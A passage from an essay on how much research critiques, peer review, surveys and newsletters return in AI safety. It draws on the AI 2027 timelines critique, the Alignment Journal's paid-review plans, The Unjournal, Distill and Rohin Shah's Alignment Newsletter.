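titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the appendix and its roughly 300 lines of code. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI. Much of the critique concerns the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave about 40 to 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months, then $n$ doublings take

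$$t = T_0\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = \frac{T_0\,(1 - 0.9^n)}{0.1}.$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ approaches zero and the total approaches $10\,T_0$. The forecasters' central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months. On this curve, a time horizon of 15 minutes grows to about 10,000 hours in three years and becomes infinite nine months later.

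The date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on where it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting time horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. Because the model gives such an early date even for a system that can do almost nothing, much of its answer comes from the shape of the curve. The original version also treated the 10% as known, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. titotal argued that choosing this curve from the endless number that grow faster than an exponential required strong evidence, and that the forecasters had none.

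The forecasters had offered to pay for criticism of their model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked a draft of the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it on 19 June 2025. He also agreed to drop one of the arguments for the curve, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal had shown, this change meant that progress was slower than it looked, if it mattered at all.

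The longer reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, rejects most of the critique but accepts several points. The most consequential concerned a bug in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up AI research. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about 9 months. The bug was also the main reason the model had given implausible results for past years, which the forecasters had not checked before publishing.

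The forecasters made these corrections, fixed errors found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and added a few small improvements of their own. With Lifland's estimates for the inputs, the changes moved the median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. Lifland at first doubted that the critique would move the group's overall forecast much, but later thought it might.

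The two sides ended further apart on the shape of the curve. AI Futures Project conceded that its published reasoning had been underdeveloped, but now thinks it should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, and that ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. This argument supports some kind of acceleration eventually, but it gives little support to the choices that produced the early dates, which were a constant 10% and an acceleration that starts now.

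The authors therefore readily accepted a correction to a bug that anyone could verify, but changed almost nothing in response to a disputed judgment. The critique's effect on other people is harder to judge. Nobody has reported how many readers changed a plan because of it, and a two-year shift in the median matters only if it affects someone's decisions. Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career that advanced AI might cut short.

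The two sides also disagree about what a reader should do after losing faith in a model. titotal declined to offer a replacement, saying that any other forecast would also be shaky, and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project answered that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that a plan which holds up under uncertainty must allow for AI arriving soon. They are disagreeing about $G$, the gain from redirected work. Someone whose plan already suits a wide range of dates gains little from learning that one forecast was off by nine months, but someone who had turned down a long training programme because of that forecast could gain a lot.

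### Corrections that stop halfway

Critics can win over experts and still not reach the public, as the dispute behind one famous fisheries headline shows. A study led by the ecologist Boris Worm extended a trend line and projected that every kind of seafood then fished would collapse by 2048. It drew 11 rebuttals, according to Banobi and her co-authors, quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen. Worm then wrote a joint paper with many of his critics. Instead of projecting collapse, they expected stocks to rebuild in 5 of 10 well-studied ecosystems. Yet in 2010 a newspaper reported that people would eat fish to extinction by 2050, which misstated the projected year, and the report mentioned neither the rebuttals nor the joint paper.

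Ray Hilborn, the third author of the citation study, had written three of the rebuttals, so he was partly studying the influence of his own work. The citation counts do not depend on his opinion, but the sorting by attitude could. The counts also missed his side's success with Worm, which was a kind of uptake. That success may have owed as much to the two camps working together on the data as to the rebuttals. If so, it is evidence for talking to the authors rather than publishing against them.

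A second example concerns best-of-n, a simple alternative to RLHF that generates several answers, scores them all and keeps the best. Researchers often want to know how far this moves a model from its usual behaviour, and a 2020 OpenAI paper gave a supposedly exact formula for the distance. Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit, often well above the true distance. By then other researchers had used it to study over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score higher while its answers get worse. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether those results change.

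Here $p$ and $q$ are both 1, because the error is certain and someone has proved it. The remaining step is to recalculate the affected results, which might take a few days. This might not change anything important, since an overstated distance doesn't necessarily affect which method does better. Whoever does the recalculation will get less credit than the people who found the error, but may do more for researchers who rely on the old results. A critique that lists the later papers an error affects, and recalculates the results of the main one, saves each reader from having to do it.

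Many critiques narrow a claim rather than overturn it, which makes it harder to judge whether other researchers have acted on them. Researchers warned in *Nature* and in several conference papers that AI models would degrade rapidly if developers trained them on text and images produced by earlier models. Critics replied that these experiments trained each model only on the previous model's output, as if a company discarded its internet data and trained GPT-5 only on GPT-4's answers. When the critics mixed real data with the generated data, they saw little or no decline. Schaeffer and several of his co-authors were among these critics, so their account of the dispute is not independent. If the critics are right, the original result still holds under its own assumption, and researchers studying that extreme case have no reason to stop. Only people who took the result as a forecast about future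 models should change their plans.

Critiques are easiest to act on when researchers criticise work they control. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could act on doubts about its own ambitions by changing its plans, without first persuading a journal or outside researchers.

### When the critic is wrong

Critics make mistakes too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence against adversarial examples called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", and critics claimed in 2025 that it was not robust. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The critics deserve credit for disclosing the errors, but until they did, anyone who believed the first version had a mistaken reason to drop the method.

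The second term of the formula gives a rough estimate of the harm from wrongly refuting sound claims. In the invented example, if abandoning a sound claim wastes as much time as abandoning a false one saves, $L$ equals $G$, or 480 weeks. The claim has a 0.7 chance of being sound. If the critic wrongly refutes 5% of sound claims, the expected harm at full uptake is $0.7 \times 0.05 \times 480$, or 16.8 weeks. This lowers the value of the critique from 72 weeks to 55.2 and raises the break-even uptake from 5.6% to 7.2%.

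If the rate of false refutations exceeds about 21%, the critique does more harm than good, and the net harm grows as more people accept it. For claims that each have a 0.1 chance of being wrong, this threshold falls to 5.6%, because the critic has far more sound claims to damage and fewer false ones to catch. Critics of well-established results therefore need to be much more careful than critics of shaky ones.

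These figures are based on the assumption that readers believe a false refutation as readily as a true one. The original authors will usually answer a false one, which should limit the damage. But Chen and colleagues found that replies to critical letters get even less attention than the letters, so some people who read the refutation will never see the reply. The critics of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" faced the same difficulty when they revised their claims, because they couldn't be sure of reaching everyone who had read the first version.

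Showing a draft to the people it criticizes is a quick safeguard. titotal did this, and Schaeffer and colleagues want the original authors to take part in reviewing refutations. If half a week of checking cuts the rate of false refutations from 10% to 5%, it prevents an expected loss of 16.8 weeks at full uptake, so it saves more time than it takes once uptake passes 3%. The original authors may be defensive, but they know their own code and can often spot a misreading in minutes. A critic can accept their factual corrections and set aside their opinions.

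A critic can also limit the harm by claiming less. "The method fails under this attack, with these settings" remains true even if a better implementation survives, and readers can tell from it which projects to reconsider. "The method does not work" may get more attention, but it puts more of other people's work at risk if the experiment contains a mistake. Restraint also helps the critic because, according to *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper*, the original authors will focus their answer on any absolute statement.

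### Choosing a target

The same formula can help a critic choose between targets. If we ignore false refutations, the best target has the highest expected gain, $p\,q\,u\,G$, per week of the critic's time. The table compares four targets using invented numbers and assumes, as before, that redirected work recovers half its value.

| Target | Chance it is wrong | Chance of showing it | Work at stake (researcher-years) | Uptake | Expected gain (weeks) | Cost (weeks) | Gain per week |
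|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, well-checked paper | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 5% | 3.6 | 8 | 0.45 |
| The paper in the main example | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 10% | 7.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Weak paper that few people use | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 1.7 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Dataset shared by three research groups | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | 60% | 20.7 | 3 | 6.9 |

The famous paper comes last even though it has the most work at stake, because others have already checked it and its users are hard to reach. The weak paper is the easiest to refute, but hardly anyone would have acted on it. The shared dataset comes first mainly because the critic can write to all three groups. If the critic could only publish the result and hope for 10% uptake, the dataset would return about 1.2 weeks for each week of critique and fall behind the paper in the main example.

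Critics tend to target prominent papers. Chen and colleagues ranked the papers in each journal by early citations and found that the targets of critical letters averaged the 68th percentile in *PNAS* and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*, where random choice would give the 50th. They favor the explanation that a paper with more readers is more likely to have one who spots a problem. Prominence is a reasonable sign of how much other research a critique could affect. But an error is less likely to remain in a famous paper if many people have looked for one and found none, and someone else may already be working on a critique of any obvious error.

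Citations are a rough guide to how much is at stake in a critique. An unpublished tool that several teams use every day may matter more than a paper with 500 citations, most of them in introductions. A critic in AI safety can often ask other researchers directly what they plan to build on.

The claim that seems most likely to be wrong may not be the best one to critique, because other people may have noticed the same problems and put little work into it. Suppose that readers share the critic's estimate $p$ of the probability that a claim is wrong, and that the work they put into the claim is proportional to $1-p$. The expected gain from a critique is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and small when $p is near 0 or 1. A critic can do better than this by knowing something that the claim's users do not, for example from having failed to get the method to work.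 The most promising targets are claims that the critic doubts and other people are about to rely on.

Some claims are hard to refute because they are vague. InstaHide, a technique meant to keep training data private, won second place in a Bell Labs prize, but the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that its inventors never defined what they meant by private. Without a definition, an attack cannot refute the claim that InstaHide keeps data private. The best available critique of such work may be to show that it makes no testable claim. This takes less time than an experiment but gives readers less reason to abandon the work.

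Whether code and data are public affects how much work a critique takes and how likely it is to succeed. titotal could find the fault in the AI 2027 model because the forecasters had published their code. Of the 58 critiques that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, 43 concerned articles with no statement about data availability, and only 3 concerned articles whose data were declared available. This may partly explain why so few of those critiques contained any analysis. A critic choosing between two equally important papers should usually start with the one whose code runs, although that leaves the least transparent work with the fewest checks.

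Whether other researchers act on a critique also depends partly on the critic. In the fisheries study, rebuttals in *Nature* and *Science* averaged 1.7 pages and drew less attention than those in more specialised journals, which averaged 7.2 pages. Longer arguments may be more persuasive, or specialised journals may reach more of the people who work on the subject. *Ten Simple Rules* recommends publishing in the same journal as the original, so that its readers see the reply, and making points of interest beyond the one dispute. A critic who wants to change a few projects may only need to email the people running them before work starts.

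## What peer review of a single paper costs and returns

Referees have an advantage over most critics because the authors have to answer them before an editor will accept the paper. Critical letters often fail because the people who most need to read them never do. A referee has at least two attentive readers, the editor and the author, before the final version appears.

A good review may catch an error before other researchers build on it, or get the authors to close a gap in a proof or tone down a claim. Readers who can see the reviewers' opinion, or who trust the journal that acted on it, also learn whether the paper deserves their time. Herzog (2026), in *Academic publishing as a public good*, treats this guidance as central to the purpose of publishing. She argues that because anyone can post research online, readers need help deciding what to read first. She speculates that small fields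 with clear boundaries need less of this help.

Suppose two referees spend 12 hours each on a paper and its authors spend 20 hours responding, a total of 44 hours. If the referees have a one in ten chance of finding an error that would have wasted 300 hours of other researchers' time, the expected saving is 30 hours. Clearer writing saves 100 readers ten minutes each, or about 17 hours. Another 20 people learn that they don't need the paper and save the two hours each would have spent on it, or 40 hours in total. The review then saves about 87 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on guidance about whether to read the paper. Without that guidance, the review saves 47 hours, barely more than the 44 it takes. Confidential review withholds much of the guidance, because outsiders learn only that the editor accepted the paper.

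Each referee in this example spends 12 hours and might get two back by seeing a result early or picking up a technique. Authors and readers get the rest of the benefit. Economists call something like this a public good. People benefit whether or not they contribute, so each would rather someone else did the work. Anonymity further weakens the incentive to referee, because it's hard to build a reputation on reports that nobody else reads.

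In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review*, Krummel (2026) reports a trial in which reviewers scored a manuscript's quality separately from its likely impact. Over 162 reviews, they agreed more about quality. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but a referee's opinion of the methods probably deserves more weight than a forecast of the paper's importance.

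A reviewer can notice an undefined term or a missing step in a conceptual paper without being able to write the paper. Some alignment researchers doubt that review would help conceptual work much, because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, but this seems too strong. If two camps disagree about basic assumptions, though, a reviewer from one of them may only repeat that dispute.

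### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal meant to address these problems. The Alignment Journal's first announcement describes peer review as a public good that researchers undersupply because it rewards them poorly. The founders wanted to publish work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it improves no benchmark score. They think that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that only the most popular forum posts reliably get deep expert review.

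The Alignment Journal's scope is narrower than its name suggests. According to its statement of scope, a paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem would qualify, as would an argument precise enough to be proved wrong. The editors also welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but they plan to reject most benchmark papers, and most evaluations that bring no theoretical advance, without sending them to reviewers. They want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work, so a critique can count as a paper there, though a plain replication of an experiment would be harder to publish.

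A paper must be correct and add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The last criterion requires reviewers to judge importance, on which Krummel's reviewers agreed less. But it suits a journal meant to guide readers, since many correct papers are not worth reading.

During review, the reviewers stay anonymous and their discussion confidential, because the founders think that people are more honest in private and that junior reviewers need protection from reprisals. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. The founders admit that this arrangement could let a reviewer unfairly block a good paper without being held accountable.

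The most unusual feature is the "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' abstract. One reviewer writes it, drawing on the whole discussion, to help readers decide whether to read the paper. The suggested length is 150 to 500 words, and the instructions call for specific deficiencies instead of an overall verdict.

The founders tried the format on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment. One paper, *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, states in its abstract that general capabilities emerge abruptly once a model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained that the paper only works out the best way to divide a fixed capacity between specialised and general circuits, and doesn't model learning or training. Saurous added that it doesn't explain why so many general circuits suddenly appear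 above the threshold. Someone hoping to forecast sudden jumps in real systems would want to know these limits before reading the algebra.

A reviewer abstract can also point readers to a paper. Daniel Herrmann warned that a decision theory paper by Demski was dense, relied on strong assumptions and might disappoint anyone looking for new mathematics. But he recommended it to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories, a wider group than the authors' abstract would probably attract. The founders chose these examples to show the format's value, so the average reviewer abstract may be less informative.

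The authors can't rewrite a reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if neither the reviewer nor the editor will change the wording. This gives the reviewer a reason to soften the most damaging caveats. The Alignment Journal's founders expected conflict over the wording at ODYSSEY but saw very little. The authors may have accepted fair criticism, or the reviewers may have been lenient.

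Reviewer abstracts also cover only accepted papers. The journal requires every submission to already be on a public preprint server, so a rejected paper stays online without a warning. Reviewers may adapt their comments and post them elsewhere, though nobody pays them to. The journal lists papers under review on its website, so a paper's disappearance from the list without publication is a weak sign that something went wrong. This is much less useful to an outsider than a paragraph explaining the flaw.

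The founders said the journal could also fail by becoming a bottleneck where researchers chase status, adding to the noise in the field, or wasting people's time. They promised to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's feedback is positive.

*The Alignment Journal* has eight senior editors and seven advisers, including Paul Christiano. A pooled donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is paying for its first year. The journal first took submissions by invitation, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in it that anyone could submit. At that time, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Reviewers had filled three of the nine places on those papers, and two papers had no reviewer yet. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, which surveys methods of controlling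 superintelligent AI with a focus on their limitations, was closest to a full panel, with two of its three places filled. Editors at other journals also tend to say that finding willing reviewers is the hardest part of their job. It was too early to tell whether paying reviewers works.

### What the journal pays

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, published in April, set out the plan to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a review. Their suggested starting schedule has four parts:

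| Part | Payment |
|---|---|
| Base | $100, plus $20 a page without appendices |
| Excellent review | Doubles the base |
| Speed | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $300 |

A standard review of a 20-page paper, sent within three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one within two weeks would earn $1,200, or $1,500 with the reviewer abstract. The schedule pays more for quality than for speed, since a reviewer who takes an extra week to turn a standard report on this paper into an excellent one gains $500 and loses $100. In the example above, each referee gave up a net ten hours, so $600 would compensate someone who values an hour at $60.

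Paying reviewers also creates problems. Reviewers may dispute an editor's opinion of their work, or suspect that favourable reports earn more. Editors might overpay their friends. Outsiders may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Many government researchers, including those at the UK AI Security Institute, and some foreign graduate students can't accept the payments. The journal will let reviewers send the money to a non-profit, but the founders concede that this is a much weaker incentive.

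ODYSSEY provided a cheaper trial. The organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. They put the cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus $100 for the abstract. If every review was at least useful, the $300 average means about half were excellent.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond in the discussions after the conference. The founders saw this as a possible reason to tie payment to the whole conversation. They also noted that the conference deadline may explain the early promptness. By April they had neither paid the reviewers nor surveyed them, and they described no comparison group of unpaid reviewers. The trial therefore shows that reviewers can produce useful abstracts at about this level of pay, but not whether the money made them faster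 or more careful.

### When the price is worth paying

The founders think an average of about $3,000 a paper in reviewer payments is very reasonable. They compare it with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce, including salaries, and with the $1,000 to $5,000 that open-access journals typically charge just to publish one. If a paper is worth what it cost, the payments break even when

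$$\frac{\text{cost of review}}{\text{value of the paper}} = \frac{3{,}000}{200{,}000} = 1.5\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{3{,}000}{50{,}000} = 6\%.$$

A review would therefore need to raise the value of an expensive paper by 1.5%, or of a cheap one by 6%. Fixing one wrong lemma or adding one missing control could add far more than that, but whether a review is worthwhile depends on which costs we count and what the paper is really worth. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The figures for revision time, acceptance rate and the papers' true value are invented.

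| Assumption | Cost of review | Gain needed if production cost $200,000 | Gain needed if production cost $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer payments only | $3,000 | 1.5% | 6% |
| ODYSSEY's payments | $850 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Authors also spend 40 hours revising, at $100 an hour | $7,000 | 3.5% | 14% |
| Editors accept one paper in three, and reviews of the others are wasted | $9,000 | 4.5% | 18% |
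| The paper is worth a tenth of what it cost | $3,000 | 15% | 60% |
| The paper is worth ten times what it cost | $3,000 | 0.15% | 0.6% |

The last two rows matter most, because cost is a poor measure of value. A team can spend $200,000 on an experiment that teaches nobody anything, and a cheap observation can start a new line of research. Cost is a better guide to the value of the average paper, if funders on the whole get their money's worth, but individual papers can still differ greatly from that average.

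In a hypothetical programme of 20 papers that each cost $100,000, one is worth $1.81 million and the others are worth $10,000 each, so the average value equals the average cost. If review costs $3,000 per paper and makes every paper 3% more valuable, reviewing all 20 breaks even. It gains $51,300 on the best paper and loses $2,700 on each of the other 19. An editor who could pick out half of the weak papers in a few minutes would save more than $25,000, which is a good reason to reject papers before review. Riedel expects the editors to do this by hand at first, so that reviewers seldom read the weakest submissions.

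A weak paper can still be worth reviewing if many people would otherwise waste time on it. If a review costs $3,000 and people's time is worth $100 an hour, the review pays for itself by saving 15 people two hours each, even if the paper itself has no value. But those people have to see the reviewers' opinion, and they probably won't if the editors reject the paper.

The payments may also be a bad measure of what review costs the field. A fee moves money from a donor to a reviewer, but the field loses the research the reviewer would otherwise have done. If that research is worth $300 an hour to the field, ten hours of reviewing cost $3,000, whether the fee is $600 or nothing. A less accomplished researcher who reads proofs equally carefully would therefore be the better choice.

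All of this applies only to what the review adds. Authors often get comments from colleagues before submitting, which may already have caught the obvious mistakes. If the field has been reading and using the preprint for months, some of the damage from an error has already happened. A 6% gain is plausible for a paper that no outsider has checked closely, but less so for one that five specialists have already read. Journal review may be most useful to people with few expert colleagues.

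### How much of a researcher's time

The founders hope that payment will let some researchers specialise more in reviewing. They think it would be bad to have full-time reviewers who no longer do their own research, but that researchers "probably should distribute broadly over the range 0–25%" of working hours spent reviewing. They give this range as an opinion, without a calculation.

The journal's prices allow a rough check. If the fees value reviewers' time at the same rate as research time, and every paper gets one round of review, the field would spend 1.5 to 6 hours reviewing for every 100 hours it spends producing papers. The average researcher would then spend at most about 6% of their time on review. If every paper went through two rounds, perhaps because authors resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, the average would be roughly 3% to 11%. If researchers were spread evenly from 0 to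 25%, the average would be 12.5%. So most researchers would have to stay near the bottom of that range, unless papers get a good deal more review than the journal plans to pay for.

The range makes more sense as advice that different people should spend different shares of their time reviewing. At 12 hours a review and 1,920 working hours a year, someone who spends 5% of their time reviewing writes 8 reviews a year, someone who spends 25% writes 40, and a full-time reviewer would write 160. At 2.5 reviews per paper, as at ODYSSEY, 160 reviews would cover 64 papers.

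In a narrow subject, one full-time reviewer could have a say in almost everything that appears. Authors would start writing to suit that person's taste, and the reviewer's mistakes would repeat from paper to paper. A reviewer who no longer runs experiments may also lose touch with what is difficult in practice. But reviewing is a skill, and someone who checks proofs all day may become much faster at it. Full-time reviewing seems least harmful for well-defined checks, such as whether code reproduces the reported numbers, and most harmful for judgements of importance.

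The right share of time to spend on peer review also depends on how much of the reading a researcher would have done anyway, because only the extra hours count, as with critiques. The journal's plan to announce submissions and let researchers nominate themselves as reviewers should reduce those extra hours, because people will tend to volunteer for papers they already want to read.

### Reviewing without a journal

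The Unjournal organises and funds public evaluations of research that has already appeared elsewhere. It mainly covers quantitative work in economics, policy and other social sciences, and publishes ratings along with the reviews and the authors' responses. According to its introduction, authors can still submit the same work to a journal. The Alignment Journal, by contrast, intends to publish the permanent version and forbids publishing the same work in another journal or conference. The Unjournal's model restricts authors less, and its reviews can reach readers of bad papers as well as good ones. But reviewers may be less frank when their reviews are public, and authors who don't need an evaluator's approval have less reason to revise. David Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, also helped write the Alignment Journal's plans.

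The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) invited its team and outside experts to discuss whether to do more work on AI. The organisation had treated AI safety and governance as a priority area for more than a year without settling on a strategy. It had already evaluated some related work, including a survey of expert opinion on good safety practices and a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The organisers asked whether to expand into technical safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal, and how to finish evaluations soon enough to be useful.

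Their test case was *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a post by the philosopher Toby Ord from October 2025. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding successful answers, usually after a much longer stage called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Ord estimated the slopes of curves on charts whose axes the publishers had partly hidden, and inferred from them that RL uses computing power far less efficiently than pre-training and might be near an "effective limit". If he was right, one of the main ways of improving AI systems would soon get much more expensive.

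Ord's argument is a good target for review because its conclusion depends on a chain of numbers that another person could reconstruct. A series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum drew more attention to the argument in February 2026, but The Unjournal's organisers found in April that nobody had independently audited the chain. Even with the public discussion, each reader could reasonably hope that someone else would do the tedious part.

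By then the evidence had changed. A method called BroRL seemed to get past the plateaus that earlier RL training had reached. ScaleRL, another study, found that performance followed an S-shaped curve whose ceiling depended on the training method, and the team behind the Qwen models also found that results depended on the training recipe. David Manheim had published a critique of the broader argument. Ord now describes his prediction as "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

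The organisers asked whether they should still audit Ord's calculation or instead review all the evidence on how RL scales. The audit would be quicker and could show whether his conclusion followed from the charts. But a reader judging in 2026 how fast AI will improve mainly needs to know whether those charts still describe current training methods, which the audit can't show. The wider review could, but it would take far more reading. An evaluator with only a week could start with the step in Ord's argument that the newer results most directly contradict, and check the rest only if that step is sound.

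## What surveys, summaries and reading lists return

The Unjournal considered a wider review of reinforcement learning, which would have been a survey. The writer of a survey or summary reads many papers so that other people can read fewer. The value of this work depends mostly on how many people use it and what they would have read otherwise.

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, explain how one person's effort can replace effort by every reader. An author can work hard to make an idea easy, or publish a rough account and leave each reader to struggle with it. Olah and Carter call this work interpretive labour. If explaining an idea takes $a$ hours and understanding it takes each of $N$ readers $b$ hours, the total is

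$$a + bN.$$

The author spends $a$ once, while the second term grows with every reader. One more hour of explaining is worthwhile if it saves each reader more than $1/N$ hours. For a paper with 150 readers, the threshold is 24 seconds each. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each one a second would save about 28 hours in total.

When authors skip this work, the field builds up what Olah and Carter call research debt. Newcomers have to work through poor explanations and awkward notation, and established researchers specialise narrowly because they can't follow one another. The debt includes ideas that nobody has thought through properly and ideas that a few people understand much better than they have explained in print.

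The same reasoning gives a formula for the value of a survey, a summary or a reading list:

$$V = N(s + g) - c.$$

A summary saves time overall if the hours it saves readers, minus the hours they spend reading it, plus the hours they gain by choosing better what to read, exceed the hours spent writing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey takes 60 hours to write and saves 100 readers half an hour each, after subtracting the time they spend reading it. That is 10 hours less than it took to write. If the survey also leads five of those readers to a method that saves them 10 hours each, the net gain is 40 hours.

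Olah and Carter warned that explaining an idea well can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, because it often means changing the idea. They didn't think one person could do this for a whole field by writing a textbook, or that researchers could leave it to less skilled people.

The founders of the journal *Distill* hoped it would let people earn academic credit for writing explanations. Four years later, its editors no longer believed this, and Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause that might become permanent. The editors found that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored *Distill* anyway. They concluded that the main obstacles were the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. Volunteer editors often spent 50 or more hours improving an early submission,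 about as long as it took to write a short article of their own, and several burned out.

Fifty hours of editing is worthwhile if it saves 100,000 readers two seconds each, but with only 150 readers, each has to save 20 minutes. A *Distill* article could easily help readers enough to justify the work behind it and still not be worthwhile for the editor, who did much of that work.

### The Alignment Newsletter

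Rohin Shah published unusually detailed accounts of the work that went into his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter. In 2018 he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where someone suggested that colleagues take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already collected them for himself, so he volunteered to do it for everyone. He tried out the newsletter inside CHAI for almost two months and opened it to the public in April. Each issue summarised recent papers and posts, often with an opinion on them, and Shah kept all the summaries in a searchable spreadsheet.

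A year later he added up the results in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. The newsletter had 889 subscribers, and just over half of them opened a typical issue. Each issue took about 15 hours of his time and another 2 to 5 hours from two contributors, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. He had spent 700 to 800 hours in total, but only 300 to 400 of those were extra, because he would have done much of the reading anyway.

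The extra hours the newsletter took alone roughly equalled the time Shah had put into two of his research projects combined, including the papers, posts and talks. At first he wanted to read widely for his own benefit, and the newsletter added 4 or 5 hours a week. By the end of the year he was less keen to read so much, and it added 8 to 10.

Shah could not establish that the newsletter was worth writing. It was what he was best known for, but he thought the gain in reputation alone would not justify the time. His best guess was that readers got a lot of value from it, mainly because it let researchers follow more areas than before. He based this on the thanks he received, and saw a real chance that better information would reverse his conclusion.

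Apart from one colleague's comments, Shah received a comment on the content of his *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) about once every three or four weeks. On LessWrong's list of issues, 34 of the first 52 have no comments. He didn't know most of his 889 subscribers, and he estimated that all the technical and policy researchers in AI safety would make up only 100 to 200 of them. When he looked up 25 subscribers at random, six were either part of the community concerned with existential risk or AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six others were researchers with no obvious interest in the subject, and he could not easily find another five. If the first group made up the same proportion of all 889 subscribers, it would number a little over 200, which fits his estimate, but a sample of 25 is too small to confirm it.

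An issue that takes 20 hours to produce makes up for that time if it saves 150 researchers 8 minutes each. The table shows how this changes with the number of readers and the hours counted. The last column uses the roughly 950 people who opened a typical issue in 2021, many of them outside the field. The figure for a list of links is a guess based on 30 candidates an issue and Shah's estimate that he could decide in about five minutes whether an item belonged in the newsletter.

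| Work | Hours | Saving needed with 75 readers | With 150 readers | With 950 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of links without summaries | 2.5 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 9 seconds |
| Newsletter issue, extra hours only | 10 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Newsletter issue, all hours | 20 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Editing an early *Distill* article | 50 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

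Eight minutes is a low threshold for someone who would otherwise have skimmed five papers. Shah also had little competition, so there is little reason to discount the newsletter's value on the grounds that something else would have replaced it. In a reply to a comment on the retrospective, he said he was 95% confident that no AI company's safety team kept a comparable database, and one reader told him that without the newsletter they would not know how to find new work.

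In the same discussion, Shah suspected that a full-time researcher would do better, at the margin, to do more research rather than summarise everything. He expected that if he worked on the newsletter full time, it would double in length and most of the extra material would go unread.

Recruiting contributors helped for a while. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that by September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Shah credited the new contributors with returning the newsletter to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues, and with reducing his hours. He also found them easier to train than expected. By the newsletter's third anniversary, though, more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again writing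 most of the content.

Shah decided not to keep replacing them because the newsletter had changed. Early summaries mostly helped people decide whether to read a paper, while later ones more often explained its main insight so that people didn't have to read it. The later summaries were also longer and fewer, and he chose papers that mattered on his own view of alignment. He thought other researchers would pick quite a different set, and warned readers not to treat his choices as a verdict on anyone's work.

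In 2021 the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, and 39% of them opened a typical issue. That was about 950 people, up from 450 two years earlier. But the share of subscribers who clicked on a link had fallen from 10–15% to 4%, or about 100 people. Shah suggested several reasons, including that issues covered fewer items and that better summaries left people with less need to open the original. If the last reason is right, the newsletter was saving its readers time.

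By May 2022, the *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. In issue 172, which also appeared on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* that July, Shah apologised for a long gap, explaining that he had been busy and was "also a bit tired of writing it". He intended to resume but did not promise a weekly schedule. The podcast of issue 173 followed on 21 July 2022, and more than three years later the LessWrong list included no newer issue. The number of subscribers was still growing, so a lack of demand was apparently not the problem.

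### What saved minutes leave out

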